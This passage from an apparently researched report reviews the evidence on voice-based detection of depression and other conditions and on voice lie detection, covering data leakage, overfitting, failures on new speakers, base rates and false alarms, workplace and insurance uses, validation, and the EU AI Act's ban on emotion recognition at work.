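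She did argue that the SCID-5 was too unreliable to judge the software fairly. She put the agreement between clinicians at a kappa of 0.28, and said that even a perfect model would therefore reach only about 75% sensitivity and specificity. That is roughly right if half the participants are depressed. By Spearman's formula from an earlier section, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.28, or 0.53, with a reference whose reliability is 0.28. If sensitivity and specificity are also equal, that correlation equals J, so both would be about 76%. If only one in ten participants is depressed, the same reasoning gives a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 95%.

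The weak point is the 0.28, which is the agreement figure for major depression from the DSM-5 field trials, where clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way. A scripted interview like the SCID-5 generally produces better agreement, and the company's slides mention an adjudication process, which presumably meant settling disagreements between clinicians. A more reliable reference would raise the score that a good model could reach. Chang is right that errors in diagnosis make good software look worse, but those errors cannot show that a particular program is good.

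She also argued that only 4% of primary care visits in the United States include screening for depression. Even if the software gave no answer for 35% of patients, she said, it would still screen the other 65%, or about 15 times as many as now. That comparison counts everyone who receives a result, whether or not it is correct.

Kintsugi has released its core technology publicly, so other researchers can now test it on speakers, languages and diagnoses of their own choosing.

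## Why clinical results shrink on new speakers

A model that separates depressed from healthy speakers in one study often does much worse on other people. German researchers, some of them at the speech-analysis company ki:elements, trained a model on recordings from a hospital in Aachen and reported an AUC of 0.93. They later tested an Aachen-trained model at a second German clinic, in Oldenburg, where patients and healthy volunteers did the same task, describing one good and one bad event from their lives. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.63 there in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*. If the scores follow bell curves, these AUCs correspond to sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each in Aachen and about 59% each in Oldenburg.

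Results shrink partly because of real differences between the places studied. Often the original result was also too high, for reasons that researchers can identify and mostly avoid.

### The same voices in training and test

The best-documented reason is data leakage. If the same speakers appear in the training and test data, a network can recognise a voice and repeat that person's label. Yeh and colleagues found that a depression detector did far worse on speakers it had not been trained on.

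Sha, Qualter and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Detection*, checked 25 studies of depression for data leakage. The studies came from a systematic review that had favoured papers with clear reporting. After reading the papers and any published code, the researchers judged that 12 studies had leaked data or were at high risk of it.

The evidence is good for eight of the 12 papers, where the audit says that speakers or recordings appeared on both sides of the split. It is weaker for the other four. For two, the audit points only to training and validation curves that matched suspiciously well. For the third, it says the researchers "likely" spread 15-second pieces of each interview across the sets. It flagged the fourth on the grounds that the whole paper was about identifying speakers, but the paper's title describes separating a speaker's identity from signs of depression, which would be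 a remedy.

Sha and colleagues also measured the effect of leakage with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the five training recordings most similar to a test recording and gives it their majority label. They split each person's recording in two, trained on the first halves and tested on the second halves. They compared a condition in which all the test speakers were new with one in which the training data could include the first half of a test speaker's recording.

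Over 50 runs, leakage raised the average Youden's J from 0.11 to 0.28. Sensitivity rose from 42% to 60% while specificity stayed at 68%. Accuracy hardly changed (65% to 67%) because few participants were depressed. The leakage was mild, since everyone read the same passage and each recording had only two parts. Studies that cut an interview into dozens of short pieces give a classifier many more chances to match a voice to one in its training data.

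The leaks the audit found can't explain all the high scores, however. The mean J, calculated from the audit's figures for each study, is 0.57 for the 12 flagged studies and 0.56 for the other 13. Four of the five studies with a J of 0.8 or more were flagged, but so were three of the five with the lowest J. Either the audit missed some leaks or other factors also raise the scores.

### Small samples, many features and lucky seeds

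If accuracy figures were sound, larger studies would report the same accuracy as small ones or better, because models improve with more data. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, found the opposite. They gathered 77 studies that used speech to distinguish healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment, and fitted a line to the results of 59 classifiers. For Alzheimer's disease the line was

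reported accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size).

If the logarithm is natural, as is normal in statistical software, this predicts 86% accuracy in a study of 50 people and 77% in a study of 500. Berisha and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting and publication bias, both of which have a clear mechanism. Larger studies may also recruit more varied patients who are harder to classify, which would produce a similar slope.

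Overfitting often starts with the choice of features. Suppose researchers compute 1,000 features for 50 speakers, and none is related to the illness. About 50 will still correlate with the diagnosis at the usual 5% significance level, and about four will have a correlation of 0.4 or more. If the researchers pick the best features using all 50 speakers and then set some aside for testing, the chosen features will seem to work on the test speakers too, because the choice was based partly on those speakers' data.

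Publication bias, which may also have exaggerated the published signs of lying, favours the lucky results that small samples produce. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, put both effects into one equation:

measured accuracy = A + α·n^β + ζ/√n + random error.

A is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited data, and n is the sample size. The second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as n grows, so real accuracy rises with more data. The third term is the boost from overfitting, and the random error has a standard deviation of c/√n. The table is based on one of their artificial problems (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.50), with the added assumption that teams publish only results above 80%.

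| People in the study | Real accuracy | Average measured accuracy | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

Real accuracy goes up with sample size while published accuracy goes down. Saidi and colleagues also used the equation to estimate real accuracy from published results, with mixed success. For detecting schizophrenia from brain scans, they estimated a limit of 73%, with a confidence interval from 70% to 81%, and a later study of 1,100 people reported 80%, within that interval. For autism they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reached 75%, below the interval.

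Chance can also inflate a single research team's result without any outside selection. Training usually depends on random numbers, which decide who goes into the test set and where a network's internal values start. A number called the "seed" fixes their sequence. Across the 50 seeds in the nearest-neighbour experiment, accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. A team that happened to use the best seed, or tried several and kept the best, would have reported 76% instead of the average of about 65%. Only one of the 25 depression studies reported results from several seeds. The same weakness affected emotion recognition on the IEMOCAP recordings.

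### One dataset and its interviewer

Twenty of the 25 studies used DAIC-WOZ, the 189 interviews with the virtual interviewer Ellie. Any quirk of those interviews, such as the imbalance between men and women mentioned in the previous section, can therefore look like a finding that many teams have replicated.

Heavy reuse of the dataset causes a further problem. Its official split has 107 people for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. At the time of Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues' *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), the test labels were not public because of a competition, so researchers compared their models on the 35 people in the development group. Only 12 of those were depressed, so detecting one more or one fewer of them changes sensitivity by about eight percentage points. Teams that keep adjusting their models to the same 35 people will eventually fit those people's peculiarities.

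Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, were also able to use the test set of 47. They chose the settings that worked best on the development set, where a model using participants' words had an F1 of 0.85. That model scored 0.59 on the test set. A second type of model had looked much weaker on the development set, with an F1 of 0.71, but it scored 0.68 on the test set.

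The interviewer's questions are a less obvious clue to who is depressed. A person in another room controlled the interviewer, Ellie, and chose from 191 set prompts. If a participant reported a diagnosis of depression, Ellie would ask when they had received it and whether they still went to therapy. Burdisso and colleagues trained models on the transcripts of Ellie's prompts alone. The best had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the same type of model trained on the participants' answers. When they counted someone as depressed only if both models did, the F1 was 0.90, at the time the highest reported for this dataset from text alone.

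Ellie's prompts worked because her follow-up questions depended on the participant's answers. Another type of model reached an F1 of 0.84 using only the second half of the interview, where Ellie asked about mental health. It reached the same score using the whole interview, but only 0.60 using the first half. These are text models, so the result doesn't show that voice models have used the same shortcut. But a model given the full recording also receives Ellie's questions, and only removing them can rule out the shortcut.

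Watawana and colleagues found a similar effect in ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with 116 people whose diagnoses came from clinicians. One model had an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. The exact size of this difference is doubtful because the researchers had no transcripts of the interviewer and instead ran speech recognition on the audio between a participant's turns. A transcript they made in the same way for an English collection includes the interviewer line "Thanks for watching!", which speech recognisers tend to produce from near-silence. Some of the interviewer's supposed words may therefore be errors produced from the participant's pauses.

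### Depression in the Bridge2AI recordings

After criticising other studies, Sha and colleagues ran their own on Bridge2AI, a dataset of 833 people recruited at five North American specialty clinics for neurological, mood, voice and other disorders. About 775 people had filled in the PHQ-9, and 100 of them scored 10 or more. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing, and averaged results over 50 seeds, or 20 for the neural network.

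| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 49% | 59% | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 14% | 88% | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 71% | 0.02 |
| Recurrent neural network | 14% | 86% | 0.00 |

The results for anxiety and loneliness were no better. On loneliness, the neural network overfit. Its J on the training speakers rose from −0.03 to 0.79 over ten rounds of training, while its J on new speakers averaged −0.11.

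With 100 depressed people, chance could move J by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the true value for logistic regression could plausibly be as high as 0.18. That is still far below the 0.67 that the meta-analysis in the previous section obtained by pooling the best reported values. This null result is good evidence that these methods, applied to these recordings, would be useless for screening.

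It is much weaker evidence that depression leaves no trace in the voice. The first three methods used only 11 features, including jitter, the variability of pitch and speaking rate. None measured pauses or loudness. Sha and colleagues describe almost all the features' correlations with depression as close to zero, but a correlation with a rare condition is always small. For a feature with continuous values,

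correlation = √(12 × p × (1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5),

where p is the share of people with the condition. With p at 13%, even a feature that separated the two groups perfectly would have a rank correlation of only 0.58. The strongest correlation, −0.08 for speaking rate, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. It is also in the expected direction, with depressed people speaking more slowly, although one correlation of that size among 11 could easily be due to chance.

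The recordings and models were also unfavourable. Participants read a set passage aloud, which may carry less emotion than free speech, though the researchers say a story-recall task gave essentially the same results. The researchers could not use speech embeddings because they did not have the raw audio, and they did not tune the models' settings. Patients at a voice clinic may also have rough or breathy voices for reasons unrelated to mood, which makes depression harder to detect. This difficulty is realistic, because doctors see such patients in ordinary practice too.

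### Schizophrenia and autism in other languages

A new language is a harder test than a new speaker. *Acoustic Patterns in Schizophrenia* (Parola, Simonsen and colleagues, 2018) notes that clinicians who rate patients' voices report severe abnormalities, but studies that measure the sound find weaker and less consistent ones.

Members of the same group then built models from recordings of 231 people with schizophrenia and 238 matched controls, who spoke Danish, German, Mandarin or Japanese. *Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (Parola, Rybner and colleagues, 2023), a conference abstract, reports an F1 between 70% and 80% on new speakers of the training language. On a new language, F1 fell close to chance, and training on several languages raised it to between 55% and 60%.

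*Vocal markers of schizophrenia* (Parola, Jessen and colleagues, 2024) covers 217 patients and 221 controls in three languages. F1 was about 0.75 within a language but about 0.50 for models trained on several languages, the same as tossing a coin when the groups are of equal size. The researchers had taken care to limit overfitting, so the drop probably reflects real differences between the languages or the recordings rather than an inflated within-language score.

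Astrid Rybner, a member of the schizophrenia team, led a similar test for autism in 2022. Her group's models performed about as well as published ones on new participants in the same study, but did not carry over well to a different speaking task, or at all to a new language.

In a newer study, *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech*, Kakouros and Myllylä (2026) trained models on the 88 eGeMAPS features of speech from children speaking Finnish, French and Slovak. They overstate their results when they describe transfer to an unseen language as moderately successful for Finnish and Slovak. The table compares the models' accuracy with the share of clips that came from autistic children, which is the accuracy of a program that always answers "autistic".

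| Language | Always "autistic" | Trained on the same language | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| Slovak | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| French | 57% | 68% | 28% |

On an unseen language, the models never did better than always giving the same answer. Within a language they did only modestly better, and in Finnish they did no better. The Finnish and French groups had only 12 and nine children. The autistic children in those groups were recorded during therapy sessions, and the Finnish controls at a school, so a model could have learned to recognize the setting instead of autism. Kakouros and Myllylä themselves suggest that the Finnish autistic children may have spoken more expressively because they knew the clinicians.

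### Frozen models in new places

The most informative test applies a finished model to data from elsewhere, without retraining or adjustment. Several teams did this in 2026. The largest of these tests, *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026), used the model that Kintsugi released, which its developers had trained on calls from about 35,000 people.

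The model's AUC was 0.706 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.708 on E-DAIC, an extension of the same collection. This is a success on speakers the model had not been trained on, though the two results are closer to one test than two. An AUC of 0.71 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each, or a J of 0.30. Kintsugi's published study of an earlier version reported a J of 0.45.

Wiley and colleagues then applied the model to 136 pregnant women recruited online, each of whom had completed two depression questionnaires. The model's AUC on the same recordings was 0.51, no better than guessing, when judged against the PHQ-8, and 0.65 when judged against a modified version of the Edinburgh scale, designed for women around childbirth.

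A possible explanation is that the PHQ-8 has questions about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy affects anyway, while the Edinburgh scale focuses on feelings. The model's score correlated most strongly with the question about crying (0.26). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they had altered the Edinburgh scale's answer options, so another team needs to repeat it.

The model also did best when the women talked about their pregnancy (AUC 0.65) and worst when they read aloud (0.54). Wiley and colleagues point out that the unscripted speech resembles the calls the model was trained on. Another possible explanation is that the model, which is built on the speech recogniser Whisper, uses the words spoken. Either way, the pattern suggests that the Bridge2AI reading passage was poorly suited to detecting depression.

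A model that Wiley's team trained on the pregnant women performed at about chance, with an AUC of 0.45 on the women themselves, 0.51 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.48 on E-DAIC. On the two outside collections, its depression score predicted the speaker's sex (AUC 0.62 to 0.63) better than it predicted depression. Another classifier, using the 20 features this model relied on, could tell which collection a recording came from with an AUC of 0.88 or 0.89. The features evidently held far more information about the speakers and recording conditions than about mood.

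Models that use words also do worse on new speakers. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a model that used Chinese transcripts had an AUC of about 0.98 on its own collection and 0.67 on another Chinese collection of only 36 people. Its macro-F1 fell further, from about 0.95 to 0.27. F1, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold for classifying someone as depressed. The model still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but the old threshold misclassified most of them. A clinic would have to set a new threshold using its own patients.

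Some tests went better:

- *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* reports an AUC of 0.733 in the original data and 0.727 in an external validation. The best models used recordings of the whole conversation, so the clinician's side may have helped, as Ellie's did. With prosodic features from the patient's speech alone, the external AUC was 0.61.
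- *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) describes only a modest decline when its acoustic models moved to a different language and to people with multiple sclerosis.
- *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark of clinical speech tasks, found that transfer between datasets often came close to performance within one. These are the best results among many models for each pair of datasets, though, and the winning model differed in about half the pairs from the one that did best within a dataset. A clinic can't know in advance which model will win.

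*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) reports an F1 of up to 89.6% for Mandarin with a method that had earlier worked in Italian. Its conclusion is about the framework rather than a particular trained model. A framework can succeed again after retraining on local patients even if the original model would have failed on them.

Many of these tests are also very small. The Mandarin test in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) had only five depressed speakers, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 20 percentage points.

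### Vocal markers that held up

In the German study, patients and healthy people differed consistently at both clinics in the length of their pauses and stretches of speech. This fits the theory that depression slows speech. Timing is also easier to measure than fine detail in the sound when the microphone is mediocre.

When participants described a bad event, patients had higher jitter and shimmer than healthy people in Aachen but lower values in Oldenburg. Menne and colleagues regard these features as artefacts of the recording conditions. One clinic used an Apple tablet and the other a Samsung, and neither clinic fixed the distance between the tablet and the speaker's mouth. The patients also differed, with 67.5% taking antidepressants in Aachen and 27.3% in Oldenburg.

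Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, numbers that describe the overall shape of a sound's spectrum, also held up across the two clinics. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, a Brazilian study, reports that the second coefficient was the most important feature in five of seven models and that a Japanese study had also singled it out. In the Bridge2AI data, however, the variability of this coefficient had a correlation of only −0.06 with depression. Microphones and rooms also change the spectrum, so a model that relies on these coefficients needs testing on equipment other than what recorded its training data.

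For autism, the distribution of pitch mattered in all three languages that Kakouros and Myllylä studied, but the other useful features varied by language. A companion paper, *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (2026), adds voice quality and intensity. Pitch is a plausible marker because earlier research had also found it unusual in autistic speakers, but some of them have exaggerated pitch and others flat pitch. Even a real average difference between groups can therefore be a poor guide to a particular child.

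## From a score to a decision about one person

A test's accuracy can also be a poor guide to a particular person. Even if a voice test for depression keeps its published accuracy on new speakers, which many of the models in the previous section failed to do, most of the people it flags may still not be depressed.

### What a flag means

The share of flagged people who really have a condition is the test's positive predictive value. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group:

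positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The numerator is the number of people the test flags correctly, and the denominator is that number plus the people it flags wrongly. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, using the 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity from Kintsugi's published study.

| Base rate | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Positive predictive value |
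|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 247 | 14 | 13% |
| 10% | 71 | 234 | 29 | 23% |
| 30% | 213 | 182 | 87 | 54% |
| 45% | 320 | 143 | 130 | 69% |

The last row resembles the study itself, in which just over 45% of volunteers had questionnaire scores that indicated depression. Mazur and colleagues reported a predictive value of 69%, but they note that only 8.6% of Americans have major depressive episodes. At that rate, the predictive value would be about 20%, though a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis.

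The test still provides some information. At a base rate of 10%, a flag raises a person's chance of being depressed to 23%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a flag. It is sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that the test flags, which here is 0.71 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.7. Multiplying the odds of depression before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag.

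Voice stress devices provide much less. In the jail study reported by the National Institute of Justice, 14% of the men lied, and the devices flagged 15% of lies and 8.5% of truthful answers. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 men, the devices would flag 21 of the 140 liars and 73 of the 860 others, so 22% of the flagged men would be lying. Among the men they cleared, 13% would be lying, almost the same as the 14% in the whole group. With the CVSA alone, 11% of flagged men would be lying, slightly less than in the whole group, because it flagged a larger share of truthful answers than of lies. With the LVA alone, 41% of flagged men would be lying, but that figure rests on very few liars.

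If the devices deter lying, as they appear to, their flags become less reliable, because truthful people make up more of those flagged. In the earlier survey without the devices, 40% of the men lied, and at that rate 54% of the flagged men would have been liars.

For rare events, even a much better test produces mostly false alarms. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records, not voices. They then calculated how many flagged people would die by suicide or harm themselves again if an algorithm had a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, 0.1% of flagged people would do so. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, 2% die by suicide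 within a year, and 17% of flagged people would. In the same group, 16% harm themselves again, and 66% of flagged people would. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first.

With Kintsugi's error rates, a program that screened 100,000 people would flag about seven of the ten who would die by suicide that year, along with about 26,000 others. This is only an illustration, since those error rates are for depression. Screening for insurance fraud has the same problem if fraud is rare. Suppose that 2% of claims are fraudulent and that a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which is far better than any independent test of voice-based lie detection has found. Out of 10,000 claims, it would flag 180 fraudulent ones and 980 honest ones.

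Studies often recruit equal numbers of people with and without the condition, which hides this problem. The base rate is then 50%, and a test as accurate as Kintsugi's would have a predictive value of 73%.

### Moving the threshold

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which its software flags someone. But the scores of people with and without the condition overlap, so a higher threshold also misses more people who have it. The next table shows the trade-off for 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed. It assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the software separates the groups as well as Kintsugi's did.

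| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 90 | 480 | 16% |
| 71% | 74% | 71 | 234 | 23% |
| 33% | 95% | 33 | 45 | 42% |
| 13% | 99% | 13 | 9 | 59% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct. But even at the threshold in the last row, which misses 87 of the 100 depressed people, about two in five flags are wrong. The figures in that row also depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, because they concern only the most extreme scores. The software can reduce both kinds of error at once only by separating the groups better or by declining to answer in some cases. Kintsugi's program declined to answer for scores between 0.4449 and 0.5631 on a scale from 0 to 1.

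The best threshold depends on the harm that each error does. Let H be the harm of acting against or treating someone who does not have the condition, and B the benefit of acting when they do. If p is the probability that they have it, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

p > H ÷ (H + B).

If wrongly punishing an honest person is ten times as bad as letting a dishonest one go, the probability of dishonesty must exceed 91% to justify punishment. If missing a depressed patient is ten times as bad as giving a healthy one an unnecessary questionnaire, a 9% probability of depression is enough to justify the questionnaire. The two decisions need different thresholds, even if they use the same software.

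### Errors that fall on the same people

Average error rates can also hide differences between groups. Kintsugi's software identified 74% of the depressed women but only 59% of the depressed men. It wrongly flagged 31% of the other women and 16% of the other men.

Youden's J was 0.43 for both sexes, so the software distinguished depressed from non-depressed people about equally well in men and women, but it gave women higher scores. Separate thresholds for men and women could therefore remove most of the difference, at least in this sample. No threshold can do this for a group whose voices the software reads less accurately. *Developing and adopting safe and effective digital biomarkers to improve patient outcomes* warns that the error rates of such tools may vary between patient populations, which is one reason to test them on the people they are meant for.

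Repeated screening can increase the number of people wrongly flagged. Suppose an employer screened its staff with this software four times a year. If the errors were independent, 77% of women and 50% of men without depression would be wrongly flagged at least once a year. If the errors came entirely from lasting features of a person's voice, the same 31% of women and 16% of men without depression would be flagged every time. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A second positive result is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because the person's ordinary voice may have caused both.

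*Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi's 2023 study of 86 US patent applications, describes how such errors could build up. Some of the proposed systems keep learning from their own output, so an early mistake can influence later judgements. One application describes routing calls according to operators' recorded skills. Boyd and Andalibi point out that operators who handle angry callers well would be sent more of them, which could exhaust the best staff. They also imagine a factory system that reads faces and plays calming music to workers who look angry. If it kept misjudging one Black worker as angry, the repeated interruptions might eventually make that person angry.

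### Where companies use or propose voice scores

The most established workplace use is in call centres. According to Tech Brew, the insurer MetLife has for years used software that listens to its agents' energy, pace and tone, and shows a coffee cup on the screen when they sound tired. In 2026 Burger King began testing a headset called "Patty", built on OpenAI's technology, that rates how friendly drive-through workers are. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, a trade-press opinion piece, says, without naming any, that many vendors still sell dashboards that show agents' moods, inferred from their voices, even though European law now bans most such uses at work.

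Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and tone of voice, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). The newspaper also lists patents or patent applications by Amazon (tracking emotions by voice), Nvidia (inferring emotions from audio), Microsoft (recording body language and expressions in meetings) and Meta (a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions from recordings of their voice and surroundings). Most patents never become products, so the list is stronger evidence that these companies are interested in the technology than that they use it.

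Boyd and Andalibi studied 86 patent applications, filed between 1998 and 2020, that show what inventors expect employers to do with the results. Speech was an input in 37 of them, and 11 were designed particularly for job interviews. Twenty-three proposed actions that could directly affect someone's employment, most often performance evaluations. One listed "laying-off underperforming employees" as a possible use of the output. Some of the systems were designed to detect only negative states such as anger, so an operator who sympathised with a frustrated customer might be marked down for it.

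Forty-one of the applications contained no information about training data. Inventors have a commercial reason to leave it out, since details help competitors, but without it nobody can judge from the application whether the system would work.

Insurers are another market. Clearspeed, a San Diego company, asks policyholders a few yes-or-no questions, analyses the sound of their answers and reports "minimal" or "elevated" risk. It offers this at every stage from application to renewal. Deloitte's *Voice analytics* advertises a similar service for recruitment, insurance claims, loan applications and detecting insider threats.

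### The evidence vendors offer

Kintsugi is unusual in having published its error rates in a medical journal. Deloitte promises "a high degree of accuracy". Clearspeed's insurance page gives no error rates and instead cites the technology's adoption by insurers and higher fraud detection rates (Clearspeed, 2025). As in the British benefit trials, closer checks alone could raise the detection rate, so it should be compared with the rate for an equal number of claims chosen in another way and checked just as closely.

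Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech* reports two of Clearspeed's successes. In 2018 the company screened 715 Afghan commando recruits in less than 20 hours, and several whom it had flagged as high-risk later deserted. Judging that result requires knowing how many flagged recruits stayed and how many cleared recruits deserted, but the article gives neither number. The insurer Allianz found more than £92.6 million in fraudulent claims in the first half of 2025, and its executives called the software central to their strategy. That total includes any fraud Allianz would have found without the software, and it does not show how many honest customers faced extra checks.

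### Why a human reviewer may not help

Clearspeed's elevated-risk cases go to follow-up review, so a company might argue that a person makes the decision. Whether this helps depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose a reviewer receives only the scores of the 305 people flagged at a 10% base rate, 71 of whom are depressed. Clearing half of them at random would remove about half of the false alarms and half of the correct flags, so the share who are depressed would stay at about 23%. Clearing the lowest scores first would work better, but that is the same as raising the threshold.

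To correct the software's mistakes, a reviewer needs evidence that helps tell true flags from false ones and that the score does not already reflect. For depression this could be an interview, and for an insurance claim it could be a receipt or a witness. Listening to the recording can help too, as it did for the interviewers in the LVA study of police suspects. But the reviewer should form a view before seeing the score, because the score may influence what they hear.

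Companies sometimes propose to use a voice score in cases where there is little other evidence to check it against. Clearspeed's *Workers' Compensation Claims* says that insurers must often decide these claims on self-reported details with "limited objective evidence". That shortage makes a voice score more attractive, but it also makes the score harder for a reviewer to check.

Users may not learn of the errors from experience either. An employer that rejects a candidate because of a voice score never finds out how that person would have performed. Boyd and Andalibi similarly argue that the failures of workplace systems are much less visible to managers than the emotions the systems claim to reveal. One patent application presents removing human judgement about a person's intentions as an advantage.

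### Stages of validation

Researchers in digital medicine have a standard method for deciding whether a measurement is fit for a purpose. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) proposed its three stages in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. They say the stages are necessary but do not cover everything. A developer must also show clinical utility, meaning that using the measurement helps patients or provides useful information about their care. The table applies the stages to pauses as a sign of depression.

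| Stage | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the phone record the sound correctly? | Play known sounds to several phones, in quiet and in noise, at different distances |
| Analytical validation | Does the software measure pauses? | Compare its results with pauses that people have marked by hand |
| Clinical validation | Do longer pauses indicate depression in these patients? | Compare them with clinicians' diagnoses |
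| Clinical utility | Does using the software help? | Compare clinics that use it with clinics that don't |

*A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* notes that a 2024 extension added a check on whether people can use the device properly, and that European and American medicines regulators have cited the scheme.

Some speech measures pass the second stage. *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* describes a measure of how precisely people articulate, which correlated at 0.9 with speech-language pathologists' ratings. The eGeMAPS pause feature would do worse, because it also counts some consonants. No one can carry out this stage for the CVSA without a definition of what the chart measures.

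Most of the individual numbers in a speech embedding also have no accepted reference to compare them with. Goldsack and colleagues say that developers without such a reference need stronger evidence that their measurement is clinically valid and useful.

That evidence is rare. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies and found that only two had validated their results on an independent sample. Participants did a set speaking task in 54 of the studies, and only three studies captured speech passively in daily life. The task can also affect the result. In one study, descriptions of a picture predicted loneliness, but stories the same people told freely did not. A program that works on picture descriptions therefore needs another test before anyone uses it on phone calls.

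The final test should take place in the target population. A developer should fix the software and its threshold in advance, apply them to everyone who would normally be screened, and establish the truth for cleared people as well as flagged ones, or at least for a random sample of them. The assessors should not know the scores.

Such tests have to be large when the condition is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 320 true cases. At a base rate of 2%, that means testing about 16,000 people.

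### Three uses

Research on groups requires the least accuracy, because no individual suffers from a wrong score. But errors still shrink the differences researchers want to find. If 10% of the workers at one company are depressed and 15% at another, software with Kintsugi's accuracy would flag 30.5% and 32.75%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.25, because errors multiply a difference in base rates by Youden's J. Researchers would need about 6,700 people per company to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, instead of about 680 with perfect measurement.

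This assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups. Kintsugi's error rates differ by sex, so if 10% of women and 10% of men were depressed, the software would flag 35% of women and 20% of men. A company with a larger share of women would seem to have a higher rate of depression, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

Triage, in which a flag leads only to a proper assessment, can be reasonable even with modest accuracy. Its value depends on what the clinic would otherwise do. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 88% each, measured against a fuller assessment. A clinic that gave the questionnaire to 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, would find 88 of the 100 and wrongly flag 108 others. If it gave the questionnaire only to patients flagged by voice software, it would need about 348 questionnaires and would find 62 of the 100 depressed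 patients. This estimate assumes that the software's result depends on the diagnosis only through the questionnaire score.

The voice test would therefore avoid 652 short questionnaires but miss 26 people the questionnaire would have identified. A clinic that currently screens almost nobody might accept that, but one that can give everyone the questionnaire should do so. *A review of studies using machine learning to detect voice biomarkers* (2024), whose lead author was sponsored by the voice-analysis company Canary Speech, also found that voice tests performed worse than the PHQ-9.

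Triage is also fair only if being flagged does people little harm and the second step relies on different evidence. An insurer that pays cleared claims quickly and investigates the rest delays the honest people it flags, 980 of them in the invented example above. The insurer would need to show that the voice score picks out fraudulent claims better than its existing checks or a random draw.

Penalizing someone based on the score alone would require far more accurate software. If the probability of guilt must be about 91% and 10% of the people tested are guilty, the likelihood ratio must be about 90, which a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would have. Kintsugi's ratio was 2.7, and the devices in the jail had a ratio of 1.8. Repeating the test would not raise the ratio to 90 if the same features of a person's voice cause the same error each time.

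Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told the newspaper that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers did not use them for negative feedback. The same condition would be sensible for voice analysis, at least until a vendor can show error rates low enough to justify a penalty.

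## European Union rules on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned most software that infers the emotions of workers or students from their voices, however accurate the software is. Companies may still infer emotions from their customers' voices, and the police may use lie detectors where other law allows it. Most of the special duties for those uses do not start until December 2027.

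### The text of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a longer list that it classes as high-risk. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, including those of the voice.

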